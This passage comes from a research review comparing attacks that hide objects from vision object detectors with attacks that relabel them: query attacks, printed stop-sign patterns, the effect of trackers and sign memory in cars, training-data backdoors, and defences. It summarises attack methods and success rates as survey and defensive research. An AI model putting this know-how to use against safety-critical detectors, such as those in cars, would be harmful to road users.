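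Neither YOLOX nor DINO served as a surrogate, so these results don't show how well they would withstand a white-box attack.

The benchmark cannot show whether relabelling or hiding transfers better. Its main tests include no hiding attack, because Winter and colleagues found no recent one with available code. They also never checked whether a relabelled object received the label the attacker chose. Their classification score is the same whether the detector calls a stop sign an umbrella, calls it a kite or misses it.

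### Querying the victim directly

If an attacker can query the victim detector, hiding and relabelling can be compared without a surrogate. Navaratnarajah, Kelly and Chockler (2025) made this comparison in *Out-of-the-box* with BlackCAtt, an attack that can hide, relabel or create objects. They tested it on YOLOv11, Faster R-CNN and the transformer detector RT-DETR, using COCO pictures in which the detector reported exactly one object. Relabelling counted as a success if the detector gave the object any label other than the original.

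BlackCAtt first looks for a small set of pixels that is enough for the detector to report the same object when the rest of the picture is masked. Finding this set takes about 2,125 queries, but the attacker can reuse the set for all three goals. BlackCAtt then adds noise to these pixels and keeps the smallest change that works. For 62% of the objects that YOLOv11 detected, some of these pixels lay outside the object's box, so the attack can sometimes hide an object without touching it.

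The basic version uses only the victim detector's boxes and labels, while other versions also use its confidence scores to guide the search. Navaratnarajah and colleagues compared these versions with three existing query attacks: Sparse-RS, Square Attack and Parallel Rectangle Flip Attack (PRFA). The table shows success rates on YOLOv11 in percent.

| Attack | Hiding | Any other label | Creation |
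|---|---|---|---|
| BlackCAtt, boxes and labels only | 28.4 | 17.2 | 49.8 |
| BlackCAtt, with scores | 58.2 | 4.6 | 65.3 |
| Sparse-RS | 76.9 | 5.6 | 88.2 |
| Square Attack | 27.7 | 5.4 | 79.2 |
| PRFA | 17.7 | 0.2 | 55.6 |

The rows use different limits on distortion, so they are not comparable. The first row allows an LPIPS of up to 0.05, the next two allow changes to at most 0.5% of the picture, and the last two limit the overall size of the change. Within each row, hiding succeeded more often than relabelling, and creation succeeded most often.

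When relabelling worked, it also took more queries and changed the image more. The version of BlackCAtt with scores needed an average of 204 queries to relabel an object, 133 to hide one and 56 to create one. The average LPIPS was 0.081 for relabelling, 0.069 for hiding and 0.042 for creation.

Hiding also succeeded more often than relabelling on RT-DETR, where Square Attack hid 8.1% of objects and relabelled 2.5%. The same was true on YOLOv11 in pictures with several detected objects, where success rates were much lower. In those pictures, BlackCAtt with scores succeeded 16% of the time at hiding an object and 1.1% of the time at relabelling one.

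These attacks tune the change to the victim, so a mismatch between two models can't explain why relabelling did worse. Relabelling may also do worse in transfer partly because it is harder on any detector. But the low rates could also come from a poor choice of loss, and Navaratnarajah and colleagues suspect that their loss for relabelling gave the search too little guidance. The table gives some support for this, because the version of BlackCAtt that works without scores relabelled 17% of objects, while the version with scores relabelled fewer than 5%, though under different limits.

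Their preliminary tests also show that relabelling isn't always rarer than hiding. In these tests, they made a single change to the same kinds of pixels, such as blurring them, without searching for the best result. Blurring the pixels inside the box hid 1,241 objects and relabelled 643 on YOLOv11, but it hid 17 and relabelled 29 on Faster R-CNN, and hid 17 and relabelled 137 on RT-DETR. Part of the reason may be that Faster R-CNN and RT-DETR reported most of their objects with a confidence above 0.9, while many of YOLOv11's detections were much closer to the threshold and easier to hide.

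## What happens on physical objects and across video frames?

An attacker who can alter pixels can compute a new change for every picture, but a printed pattern stays the same while a passing car's camera may record hundreds of different views of it. In tests with printed stop signs, it was easier to keep the detector from reporting "stop sign" than to make it report the same chosen label across views. The effect on a car also depends on its tracking and sign memory, which carry earlier detections forward to later frames.

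### What a printed pattern has to survive

Early tests suggested that printed patterns might not fool detectors at all. *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* (2017) tested printed, altered stop signs by simulating a car driving past them, and found the attack ineffective, probably because the distance kept changing. *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) adds that a pattern must work at many sizes, viewing angles and light levels, even when the detector places its box slightly differently.

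Attackers addressed this by averaging the loss over many simulated views, a technique called expectation over transformation. In simplified form, the attacker looks for the altered object x′ that minimises

average over views t of L(t(x′), O*) + c × (size of the change),

where L is the attack's loss, O* is the false list, and t is a random combination of distortions such as rotation, resizing and a new background. At each step, the attacker runs the detector on a batch of simulated views and averages the gradients. A change that helps in one view but hurts in most others therefore tends to cancel out. A smaller c allows a more visible change, which usually survives distortion better.

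The technique works for either goal, since only L and O* differ. Attackers often add terms to account for printing. Nguyen and colleagues describe two from a 2019 patch by Thys and colleagues. One favours colours a printer can reproduce, and the other favours smooth patterns over fine noise, which a camera may not capture. Even with simulation, attackers still need a lot of trial and error. *Talk Proposal* (2019), by the team behind the ShapeShifter attack on stop signs, reports repeated rounds of designing, printing and testing.

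A low average loss doesn't guarantee success in every view, and this matters more for producing a chosen label than for hiding the object. In the earlier worked example, a shift of 2 in both class logits left the stop sign detected, a shift of 3 hid it, and a shift of 4.5 made it an umbrella. Suppose a printed pattern produces those three shifts at long, medium and short range. The detector would report a stop sign, then nothing, then an umbrella, so the pattern would remove the old label in two views but produce the new one in only one.

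### A chosen label on a printed stop sign

In the main physical test of chosen labels, Chen, Cornelius and colleagues (*ShapeShifter*, 2018) printed three altered stop signs, designed to make Faster R-CNN report a person, a sports ball and any wrong label, respectively. They had white-box access and changed only the red part of each sign, so people could still read the white lettering.

The researchers first photographed the signs indoors at 15 combinations of distance and angle, from 5 to 40 feet and from 0° to 60°. They then filmed through the windshield while driving towards each sign from about 200 feet away at 5 to 15 mph. An ordinary stop sign stood beside it as a control. The table counts photos and video frames by what the detector reported for the altered sign. For the indoor photos, this is the label with the highest score.

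| Sign and test | Target label | Other wrong label | Nothing | Stop sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person, 15 photos | 13 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Sports ball, 15 photos | 6 | 8 | 0 | 1 |
| Any wrong label, 15 photos | no target | 10 | 1 | 4 |
| Person, 405 frames | 190 | 0 | 214 | 1 |
| Sports ball, 445 frames | 161 | 0 | 284 | 0 |
| Any wrong label, 367 frames | no target | 6 | 361 | 0 |

During the drives, the detector reported a stop sign in only one of 1,217 frames, but it gave the target label in just 47% of frames for the person sign and 36% for the sports-ball sign. In nearly all the other frames it reported nothing. The detector found the ordinary sign in every frame, so distance alone doesn't explain the misses.

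Indoors, the sports-ball sign worked from 20 to 40 feet, but at 5 to 15 feet the detector usually called it a cake. During the drive, by contrast, the sports-ball label appeared as the car came closer. The target label therefore appeared at only some distances, and those distances may depend on the label. Chen and colleagues noticed that the detector could recognise a kite when it looked small, but not a truck, so a stop sign would be hard to pass off as a truck from far away.

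All three signs failed at 5 feet and 60°, where the detector reported a stop sign with a confidence of at least 0.70. Chen and colleagues had not simulated this kind of slanted view.

They counted detections with a confidence of at least 0.3, instead of the software's default of 0.5, and described this as a stricter test. The lower threshold is stricter for removing the stop sign but more lenient for producing the target label. At 0.5, the person sign would be detected as a person in 9 of the 15 photos instead of 13, because four of the "person" detections scored between 0.41 and 0.49. The stop-sign label would still be the top result in only one photo.

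These results show that it was harder to keep the detector predicting a chosen label than to keep it from predicting the old one, but they don't show how a sign made for hiding would have compared. The loss function may also have contributed to the misses because, unlike TOG's, it had no term to preserve objectness.

### Hiding and creating signs on video

A few months later, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues tested the hiding attack in *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (2018). They minimized the highest "stop sign" probability that YOLOv2 gave any candidate box, which also lowered the probabilities of other boxes that could replace the best one. They tried a poster that covered the whole sign and a pair of rectangular stickers, and filmed each while approaching from 30 feet away. The table shows the share of frames in which the detector reported no stop sign. The Faster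 R-CNN figures measure transfer, because the patterns were computed on YOLOv2.

| Detector and place | Poster | Stickers |
|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2, indoors | 85.6% | 85.0% |
| YOLOv2, outdoors | 72.5% | 63.5% |
| Faster R-CNN, indoors | 85.9% | 58.9% |
| Faster R-CNN, outdoors | 40.2% | 18.9% |

The detector often found the sign again when one of the stickers began to leave the camera's view. The poster didn't have this problem, because some of its pattern was always visible.

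Eykholt and colleagues counted every frame without a "stop sign" box as a success, which is the looser "source label lost" test. By the same count, ShapeShifter's signs succeeded in more than 99% of drive-by frames, although two of them were designed to produce a particular label. The two studies used different detectors, pattern sizes and thresholds (0.8 for Eykholt and colleagues' test on Faster R-CNN, 0.3 for ShapeShifter), so this doesn't show that ShapeShifter was the better hiding attack.

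They also tried a creation attack, placing stickers on a wall and a cupboard to make YOLOv2 detect stop signs there. The attack worked in 25% to 79% of frames, depending on the video. They called these results preliminary and left for future work an attack that changes the label but keeps the box.

Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *Seeing isn't Believing*, tested hiding and creation over longer distances. For hiding, they put stickers on about a quarter of a stop sign. For creation, they used a 60 cm poster designed to make the detector mistake it for a stop sign. They filmed both from a moving car and measured the share of frames in which each attack worked.

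| Drive | Hiding | Creation |
|---|---|---|
| Straight road, 6 km/h | 75% | 63% |
| Straight road, 30 km/h | 72% | 76% |
| Crossroads, 6 km/h | 64% | 81% |
| Crossroads, 30 km/h | 60% | 78% |

Hiding worked better at long range, succeeding in 89% of frames at 20 to 25 metres but 70% at 10 to 15 metres, and it worked better at wide angles than head-on. Creation worked better at short range and narrow angles. Zhao and colleagues explain that a detector recognises a nearby sign more easily, so the sign is harder to hide, while distance and slanted views blur the features the camera must capture for a creation attack to work.

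A label switch has to weaken the evidence for the real object and supply evidence for a false one. It might therefore fail at long range because the new label's features are too faint, and at short range because the old label's features are too clear. ShapeShifter's drive-by results fit the long-range explanation. At short range, however, the detector labeled the sign meant to pass as a sports ball a cake, so the old label's features don't account for every failure.

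Zhao and colleagues also trained some stickers on realistic street scenes, with the sign on a pole beside a road, instead of random backgrounds. This raised the success rate for hiding from 31% to 53% on YOLOv3 and from 43% to 67% on Faster R-CNN. A detector uses the road and pole as evidence for a stop sign, so an attacker who doesn't simulate them will overestimate how well a printed pattern works.

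### People, aircraft and what counts as disappearing

Research on attacks involving people focused on hiding them from detectors. Thys and colleagues (2019) designed a patch to stop YOLOv2 from detecting the person in the picture. In *Making an Invisibility Cloak* (2019), Wu, Lim and colleagues trained patterns to lower the objectness scores of several detectors and tested the patterns on posters and clothes. Hiding suits someone who wants to avoid a surveillance camera, because that person gains little from choosing which wrong label the detector reports.

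Attacks are still usually measured by whether the object disappears from the detector's output. *ColorFD* (Guo, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) uses several small squares of plain colour to attack detectors that find aircraft in images taken from above. The attack doesn't need the detector's gradients. It tries many positions and colours, keeps the combinations that work best, and mixes them to make new candidates. To score a candidate, it takes the highest confidence among the boxes that still mark each aircraft correctly, then adds these values for all the aircraft in the picture. A lower total means a more successful attack.

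This method suits hiding better than relabelling. As long as the detector reports an aircraft, the search can use its confidence score to check whether a new combination is an improvement. If the attacker wanted the label "ship" instead, the detector's output would usually contain no score for "ship" until the attack had nearly succeeded, so there would be little to guide the search. Guo and colleagues don't give this reason, but it would make hiding the easier goal for an attacker who sees only the final detections.

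Like Eykholt and colleagues, they use the looser test and count an aircraft as hidden once the detector no longer gives it its source label. So the wide use of disappearance as a measure doesn't show that most physical attacks leave no box at all.

Traffic-sign researchers have another reason to prefer hiding. When Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested commercial cars in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, they used only hiding attacks because these disable sign recognition most directly. They suggest that researchers have studied wrong labels less because the consequences are less direct.

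### What a tracker does with a bad frame

A self-driving system usually combines detections from several frames before acting. A tracker links detections of the same object over time, predicts where the object will be next, and can keep tracking it for a while after the detector misses it. The system can therefore still track a stop sign even if an attack hides it from the detector in most frames.

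In *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) tested this with stop signs carrying earlier hiding attacks, including those by Eykholt and colleagues and by Zhao and colleagues. They filmed the printed signs from 45 to 4 metres away and measured how often four detectors found them in each distance range. They then put these rates into a driving simulator, where a tracker, a planner and a controller drove a car towards a stop sign at 25, 30 or 35 mph. In each frame, the simulator randomly kept or dropped the stop-sign detection according to the measured rate.

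The car never ran the stop sign under any of the five combinations of attack and detector, in ten runs at each speed. The detectors had missed the sign in 5% to 71% of cases, averaged over distance, but the tracker was always tracking the sign before the car reached its minimum braking distance, which is about 15 metres at 30 mph. Under Zhao and colleagues' attack, YOLOv3 still detected the sign in 90.4% of frames between 15 and 20 metres, which was enough for the tracker to track it.

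The averages also made some attacks look stronger than they were. Eykholt and colleagues' attack had the highest score, 71.2% on YOLOv2. But YOLOv2 couldn't detect even an unaltered sign beyond about 20 metres. Averaging its misses on that sign in the same way gives 66%, so the attack added only about five percentage points.

Wang and colleagues then redesigned the attacks to account for the car's braking distance and for how large the sign looks at each distance. This raised the rate of stop-sign violations by around 70 percentage points. Hiding attacks can therefore still be dangerous when a car uses a tracker, but they have to work where the car decides whether to brake.

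The simulator only dropped detections, so the study doesn't show what a label switch would do. If the detector calls a tracked stop sign a speed-limit sign for one frame, the effect depends on how the tracker matches boxes.

If the tracker matches only boxes with the same label, a frame in which the detector labels a stop sign as a speed-limit sign counts as a miss for the stop sign and a first sighting of a speed-limit sign. The stop sign stays on the tracker's list until too many misses accumulate, and the speed-limit sign is added only if the detector reports it often enough. If the label switch lasts, both signs could be on the list for a time.

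If the tracker matches boxes by position alone, the wrongly labelled box keeps the object on the list. A tracker that uses the latest label changes the object's label to "speed limit" at once, while one that uses the most common label so far ignores a single bad frame. With the second kind of tracker, the same number of wrong labels does more harm early in the approach, when fewer correct labels have accumulated.

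### Sign memory in commercial cars

Trackers typically drop a missing object within about three seconds, but some cars keep traffic signs in memory for much longer. In the commercial-car study, Wang and colleagues showed a sign to a parked car for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past the spot. Three of the four car models they tested still had the sign in memory every time and cleared it only after passing its position.

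For an attacker, this memory makes hiding harder and creation easier. A hidden sign must stay hidden throughout the approach, while a false sign has to appear only once. Wang and colleagues divide the approach into stretches just long enough for the car to memorise a sign. If an attack succeeds in each stretch with probability f, and the approach has m stretches, then

- hiding succeeds with probability fᵐ;
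- creation succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − f)ᵐ.

The number of stretches is m = d ÷ (vt), where d is the distance over which the detector can see the sign, v is the car's speed, and t is the time needed to memorise it. With f = 0.5 and m = 5, hiding succeeds in 3% of approaches and creation in 97%. The full formulas allow f to vary with distance.

Wang and colleagues used these formulas to reassess Zhao and colleagues' attacks. Frame by frame, with white-box access, the hiding attack succeeded about three times as often as the creation attack. Once they included sign memory, hiding succeeded in 45.1% of approaches and creation in 87.6%. They calculated these rates by treating each stretch as independent. The true rates could differ, because a printed pattern that fails at one distance may well fail at similar distances too.

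They also tested printed hiding attacks on the cars themselves, using three attack methods, two surrogate models, and stop signs and 25 mph speed-limit signs. Only 2 of the 30 combinations worked. Both hid stop signs from the same car model, and each succeeded in all three runs. The papers that introduced these attacks had reported an average transfer rate of 51.6% on other detectors.

Wang and colleagues suggest that sign memory may be a major reason for the low success rate. It can't be the only reason, because all six attacks also failed on the car that showed no such memory, and the two that worked did so on a car that had it. Poor transfer from the surrogate models could explain many of the failures.

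The tests may also understate the risk on a road, because the cars drove at only 5 mph and so had more time to detect each sign. Suppose a sign is visible to the car's camera from 30 metres, and the system needs one second to memorise it and has a 90% probability of missing it in each one-second stretch. Hiding would then succeed, by the formula, in about 24% of approaches at 5 mph and 79% at 30 mph.

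### How memory would treat a wrong label

Sign memory could help a label switch in a way that it can't help hiding, because once the car has memorised the wrong sign, later misses don't remove it. Wang and colleagues discuss this case but don't test it. They point out that the result depends on whether a new label replaces an old one.

In this example with invented numbers, a car has five independent chances to memorise a stop sign. Under a hiding attack, the detector reports nothing 90% of the time and a stop sign 10% of the time on each chance. Under a label-switch attack, it reports a speed-limit sign 40% of the time, nothing 50% of the time, and a stop sign 10% of the time. The table shows what the car has in memory after all five chances.

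| Attack and memory rule | Stop sign | Only the speed limit | No sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiding, any rule | 41% | 0% | 59% |
| Label switch, keep the first or the latest label | 19% | 78% | 3% |
| Label switch, keep every label | 41% | 56% | 3% |

The label-switch attack produces its target label in only 40% of the stretches, but under the first two rules it leaves the car with the wrong sign in 78% of approaches. It also keeps the stop sign out of memory more often than the hiding attack does, because the wrong label can block or replace the right one. If the car stores every label separately, this advantage disappears.

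Keeping the first label and keeping the latest give the same result here only because the chances don't change with distance. If the detector instead reported a speed-limit sign from far away and a stop sign from close up, a car that keeps the first label would store the speed limit. Keeping the latest label would store the stop sign, though possibly too late for the car to brake comfortably. Wang and colleagues add that if new labels replace old ones, the driver might see the display alternate between the correct and incorrect signs.

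The wrong label must also be one that the memory stores. A system that stores only traffic signs would probably ignore a stop sign labelled as a person or a sports ball, as in ShapeShifter, and treat the frame as a miss. To exploit the memory, the attacker would have to make the detector label one traffic sign as another.

### Which consequences researchers have tested

For a missed stop sign, the 2023 simulation measured whether a car crossed the stop line. The commercial-car study measured whether the car displayed the sign to the driver, not whether it stopped. It counted an attack as successful whenever the display didn't show the correct sign, so showing a wrong sign would also have counted as a success.

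*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reports that altered speed-limit signs consistently fooled a commercial car's sign recognition in real driving. This is the closest real-world evidence on making one sign read as another, and it shows that such an attack can work outside the laboratory. The result covers what the car recognised, not how its speed changed, and it can't establish whether a wrong sign is more dangerous than a missing one.

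None of these studies tested how a car responds when its detector labels a person as some other object. ShapeShifter tested the reverse, making a detector label a stop sign as a person, and recorded only the detector's output. To compare a mislabelled pedestrian with a missed one, researchers would have to run both errors through the same driving system, at the same distances and for the same number of frames.

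## Does the comparison change when the attack is planted during training?

Backdoors largely remove the advantage that hiding had in most image attacks, and sometimes reverse it. For an attacker who can only edit training data, changing an object's label is often easier than hiding the object, although the detector may still output the correct label alongside the wrong one. Attackers who can also change the training loss have achieved either effect on more than 95% of objects in COCO images.

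### What the attacker edits

The attacker pastes a small pattern (the trigger) onto objects in some of the training pictures and edits the boxes and labels that annotate those objects. To switch a label, the attacker keeps the object's box and changes its class, for example from "stop sign" to "umbrella". To hide the object, the attacker deletes its box. The detector still learns to find ordinary stop signs from the unedited pictures, so it learns the trigger as an exception.

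In a backdoor attack, ordinary training adjusts the weights over thousands of pictures until the detector gives triggered objects the answer in the edited annotations, so the attacker doesn't have to search for pixel changes that fool fixed weights. An image attack may fail to produce an unlikely target label because it can take only a few small steps. Training has no such limit, so the trigger can become evidence for a class that looks nothing like the object.

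The attacker still has to overcome the object's own appearance, which supports the right label. The attacker also has to keep the detector accurate on clean pictures, because otherwise its user may notice that something is wrong.

### The first backdoors for detectors

Chan, Dong and colleagues (2022) introduced backdoors for object detectors in *BadDet*. They planted triggers with four effects: relabelling the object under the trigger, relabelling every object in the picture, hiding the object under the trigger, and creating a false object.

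In 30% of the training pictures, the relabelling attack added a chessboard pattern to every object except people and changed those objects' labels to "person". The hiding attack added the same pattern to people in 20% of the pictures and deleted their boxes. The table shows attack success rates (ASR) in percent.

| Detector and pictures | Label switch | Hiding |
|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN, PASCAL VOC | 88.2 | 67.3 |
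| YOLOv3, PASCAL VOC | 75.7 | 55.3 |
| Faster R-CNN, COCO | 62.8 | 80.0 |
| YOLOv3, COCO | 59.4 | 57.4 |

Label switching did about 20 points better than hiding on PASCAL VOC, though the hiding experiments used a larger version of the dataset. On COCO, hiding did better on Faster R-CNN, and the two were nearly equal on YOLOv3. Clean accuracy on COCO was similar for both attacks. On Faster R-CNN, mAP was 36.1% with the label-switching backdoor and 36.9% with the hiding backdoor, and on YOLOv3 it was 53.4% and 53.9%.

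The two columns cover different objects, because the hiding attack could only remove people, while the relabeling attack turned other objects into people. This probably favors hiding in the COCO comparison. Chan and colleagues explain that COCO has many small objects that the detector can't find even with a trigger, and an object without a box can't receive a new label. People are easier to find than most COCO classes. In the Faster R-CNN model with the hiding backdoor, average precision was 56.8% for people and 36.9% over all classes.

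The trigger did more than cover part of a person. When Chan and colleagues pasted it onto people in pictures given to detectors without a backdoor, fewer than 5% of those people disappeared from the detectors' output.

Changing the target class from "person" to "sheep" on Faster R-CNN hardly affected the ASR of label switching, which was 85.2%, but lowered the ASR of hiding to 37.2%. The attacker can train label switching by relabeling any object as a sheep, whereas a backdoor that hides sheep needs pictures of real ones. Because sheep are rare, the poisoning rate for hiding fell from 20% to 1%. The supply of training examples can therefore matter more for a backdoor than how closely the target label resembles the object.

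### Both goals on the same detectors

Dunnett and colleagues compared the two goals under more similar conditions. They repeated BadDet's relabelling attack and extended its hiding attack to objects of any class by deleting the boxes of triggered objects. They tested both on COCO.

They also tested their own attack, BadDet+, which adds a penalty to the training loss:

P = Σ −log[1 − σ(z − τ)], summed over predicted boxes that overlap a triggered object closely.

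Here z is the logit for the object's true class, τ is a limit chosen by the attacker, and σ is the logistic function. A box adds about 3.0 to the penalty when z is 3 above the limit, but only about 0.05 when z is 3 below it. Training therefore lowers the true class's logit wherever the trigger appears, and the edited annotation determines whether the target label or the background replaces that class. For this reason, Dunnett and colleagues treat hiding as a label switch whose target is background.

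The table shows the percentage of triggered objects that gained the target label or lost the source label. The first three rows are for edited data alone, and the last three are for edited data plus the penalty.

| Attack and result | FCOS | Faster R-CNN | DINO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label switch, target label gained | 99.5 | 99.5 | 99.3 |
| Label switch, source label lost | 24.1 | 55.3 | 41.7 |
| Hiding, source label lost | 35.1 | 39.7 | 97.4 |
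| Label switch with penalty, target label gained | 99.3 | 99.5 | 97.3 |
| Label switch with penalty, source label lost | 97.2 | 96.8 | 98.5 |
| Hiding with penalty, source label lost | 97.0 | 98.5 | 97.6 |

When attackers only edit the training data, hiding removes the source label more often than label switching does on FCOS and DINO, while label switching removes it more often on Faster R-CNN. If each attack is judged by its own goal instead, label switching has a much higher success rate than hiding on FCOS and Faster R-CNN, but most of that lead comes from objects that got the new label and also kept the old one.

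The hiding attack that reached 97.4% on DINO also made the detector much worse at its ordinary task, lowering its clean mAP from 50.4% to 38.0%. With the penalty, clean mAP was about 44% to 45% for both goals.

Label switching compared more favourably on traffic signs. When the attack used only edited data and fixed trigger positions, relabelling removed the source label more often than deleting boxes did on FCOS, Faster R-CNN and YOLOv5, and almost exactly as often on DINO. On YOLOv5, relabelling removed it 97% of the time and deleting boxes 65%.

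A detector may learn more easily from a relabelled object than from a deleted box, because the relabelled object is a positive example of the class the attacker wants. Deleting a box adds the object to the thousands of background regions in a training picture, so it may have little effect on what the detector learns. Dunnett and colleagues found that poisoning more pictures improved hiding only modestly and lowered accuracy on clean pictures. Even when every eligible picture carried the trigger, FCOS and Faster R-CNN still gave some relabelled objects both the original label and the attacker's.

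The penalty nearly eliminates the difference on COCO, but it requires an attacker who controls training, such as a company that trains detectors for others. The two goals also had fairly similar results in photographs of real signs with physical triggers. Hiding removed the source label about four points more often than label switching on FCOS and DINO, while label switching removed it about 11 points more often on Faster R-CNN and about four on YOLOv5.

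### A mug as the trigger

Liu and colleagues tested both goals on DETR with DETOUR, whose trigger is a mug photographed from several angles. During training, they varied the mug's size, position and viewing angle so that the trigger would work anywhere in a picture. Like BadDet+, DETOUR assumes that the attacker controls training and then publishes the finished model.

The table gives results on COCO in percent. Clean mAP uses an IoU threshold of 0.5, and the last column averages success over trigger positions spaced 50 pixels apart.

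| Goal | Clean mAP | ASR, top-left corner | Average ASR over positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No backdoor | 72.2 | not applicable | not applicable |
| Relabel everything as "person" | 70.2 | 84.7 | 82.6 |
| Move each label to the next in the class list | 70.0 | 83.1 | 79.1 |
| Hide one class | 71.7 | 99.8 | 99.4 |
| Hide everything | 71.1 | 97.7 | 90.6 |

Hiding led by 13 to 17 points in the corner and by 8 to 20 points over all positions, even though DETOUR counts successes by picture, which favours relabelling.

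However, Liu and colleagues poisoned 70% of the training pictures for hiding and only 30% for relabelling, and this difference could explain some or all of hiding's lead. The mug itself probably doesn't explain it, because an older method with a fixed patch also did better at hiding. Its ASR was 99.6% for hiding one class and 96.7% for hiding all classes, compared with 85.2% for relabelling everything as "person".

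The choice of target label made little difference, even though people are far more common in the data than motorbikes. Relabelling everything as "bottle" succeeded 87.4% of the time, and relabelling everything as "motorbike" succeeded 86.3% of the time. The attack that changed every class to the next one in the list had to teach the detector many different switches, but it still came within two points of relabelling everything as "person".

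### Backdoors in learned prompts

Open-vocabulary detectors take their class names from the user. Developers train them on very large collections of images and text, which an attacker is unlikely to control. In *Backdoor Attacks on Open Vocabulary Object Detectors via Multi-Modal Prompt Tuning*, Raj and Arora (2026) instead planted backdoors while adapting an already trained detector to a small new dataset.

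TrAP keeps the detector's original weights fixed and trains about 200,000 extra numbers that enter the detector alongside the picture and the class names. It adjusts the trigger's pixels at the same time. TrAP has no poisoning rate in the usual sense, because each training picture contributes a clean copy and a triggered copy, weighted equally in the loss. The trigger starts at 20% of the object's width and height and later shrinks to 10%, because a small trigger is hard to learn from the start.

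Raj and Arora tested TrAP on Grounding DINO with six datasets. The label-switching attack changed every other class to one target class, while the hiding attack removed only objects of that class. The accuracy columns therefore show mAP over all classes for label switching and the target class's average precision for hiding, first on clean pictures and then on triggered ones. All results are in percent.

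| Dataset and training pictures | Label-switch ASR | Accuracy, clean and triggered | Hiding ASR | Accuracy, clean and triggered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles, 878 | 79 | 64.9, 15.2 | 100 | 83.5, 6.8 |
| Aquarium, 448 | 88 | 48.0, 17.3 | 100 | 51.4, 3.6 |
| Aerial drone, 52 | 83 | 46.0, 9.6 | 90 | 39.8, 35.2 |
| Shellfish, 406 | 75 | 58.5, 16.5 | 100 | 58.4, 6.9 |
| Thermal, 142 | 92 | 78.2, 55.0 | 100 | 63.9, 24.6 |
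| Mushrooms, 41 | 100 | 90.2, 82.3 | 100 | 80.4, 26.3 |

Clean accuracy was higher than before the adaptation on every dataset and for both goals, so a user would see an improvement.

Hiding scores higher almost everywhere, but its ASR is unreliable here. A simpler attack that trained only the text input also scored 100% for hiding on the vehicle pictures, yet average precision for buses was 78.6% both with and without the trigger. A bus counts as hidden under ASR if its confidence is below 0.5, whereas average precision also includes less confident boxes. The detector's confidence had probably fallen for buses in general, so they counted as hidden even though the trigger had no effect. Raj and Arora therefore require hiding to cut average precision by at least half and to leave clean accuracy above its original level. TrAP meets both conditions on five datasets but not on the aerial pictures.

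Label switching passes its separate test, an attack success rate (ASR) above 50% and improved clean accuracy, on all six datasets. Its perfect score on mushrooms is doubtful, because there were only five test pictures, and in one example the detector gave the wrong label even without the trigger. Passing on six datasets for one attack and five for the other doesn't establish that either goal is easier.

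### How well defences remove each effect

To test whether further training on clean pictures erases a backdoor, Chan and colleagues trained Faster R-CNN and YOLOv3 models with COCO backdoors on clean PASCAL VOC pictures. The success rate of label switching fell to about 18% on both detectors, but hiding still succeeded 63.0% and 50.9% of the time.

They suggest that many classes look different in the two collections, so the learned switch no longer fits. After the extra training, the detector still labelled 38% of cars as people, but only 5% of televisions. The hiding backdoor affected only people, so these results don't show whether hiding would survive as well for other classes. When Dunnett and colleagues trained traffic-sign detectors further on 50 or 100 clean pictures, both kinds of backdoor usually remained dangerous.

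A label-switch backdoor in an open-vocabulary detector can also depend on the exact name of its target. Raj and Arora reduced TrAP's success rate at getting vehicles labeled as buses from 79% to 4% by changing "bus" to "a bus" in the prompt, while changing it to "buses" reduced the rate only to 71%. They suggest that an attacker could avoid this drop by training with several versions of the name.

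Chan and colleagues also designed Detector Cleanse, a defence that flags pictures containing a trigger. It blends pieces of clean objects into each predicted box and measures how widely the detector spreads its probability across classes. A label-switch trigger keeps the probability concentrated on the target label, while a hiding trigger weakens the true class and spreads the probability more widely, so the defence checks for both unusually narrow and unusually wide spreads. At one setting, it correctly separated clean from triggered pictures 88.6% of the time for label switching and 87.3% for hiding, so neither attack was much easier to detect.

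Zeng, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *ODPure*, try to recover the correct detections rather than only flag the picture, without access to the detector's weights or training data. Their defence makes many damaged copies of a picture, using effects such as blur, noise and artificial snow at several strengths. It repairs the copies with a diffusion model, an image generator that can restore missing detail, and runs the detector on each one. It then groups overlapping boxes and chooses the final detections by vote. Real objects should keep reappearing across the copies, while a trigger should work in only some of them.

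ODPure reduced the ASR of a label-switch backdoor on COCO to 1.5% and raised mAP from 0.4% to 52.0%. For hiding, Zeng and colleagues illustrate the repair step with one type of blur on a YOLO model. Blurring alone left an ASR of 34.5%. Repairing the blurred pictures lowered it to 30.0% and raised mAP from 42.8% to 51.5%. The 30.0% is not comparable with the 1.5% for label switching because this illustration leaves out the other kinds of damage and the final vote.

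The vote also has to correct a different error for each attack. A relabelled object usually has a box in every copy, so the vote mainly has to choose the right label. A hidden object has a box only in copies where the damage disabled the trigger. Requiring a box in most copies may leave the object hidden, but a looser requirement could let more false boxes through.

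## Which attack is easier to spot from the rest of the scene?

Label switching is easier to spot than hiding if a check uses only which objects the detector reports together, because a wrong label adds an object that may not fit the scene, while hiding only removes one. A check that also examines regions the detector classified as background catches both attacks at similar rates. But attackers who knew how that check worked got past it most of the time with either attack.

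### In the picture, in the output or to a program

A person might spot an attack by seeing the altered pixels or by noticing that the detector's list of objects is odd. A program might also flag the picture automatically.

For a person looking at the picture, hiding an object and changing its label differ little in how easy they are to spot. Chow and colleagues' hiding and label-switch attacks distorted pictures by almost the same amount, and a printed patch is visible whether it hides an object or changes its label.

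In Chow and colleagues' tests, hiding objects sharply lowered the number of objects the detector reported, while switching labels left it almost unchanged. A monitor that counts only the total number of boxes could therefore detect hiding but would miss label switching. If the monitor counted each class separately, relabelling a stop sign as an umbrella would change two counts, while hiding the sign would change only one.

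Those attacks targeted every object in a picture, which makes the drop hard to miss. Hiding a single object lowers the count much less, by 43% in an average PASCAL VOC picture (2.3 objects) and 13% in an average COCO picture (7.7 objects). The monitor has no clean copy of the picture for comparison, so it needs an expected object count. In video it could use earlier frames, but detectors sometimes lose real objects between frames without any attack.

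Context-consistency checks don't need a clean copy, because they compare each detection with the other objects or the scene. A group at the University of California, Riverside, developed both checks described below, SCEME and SCENE-BERT, and helped develop the main attacks on such checks, so most of the evidence in this area comes from one group.

### How SCEME checks each region

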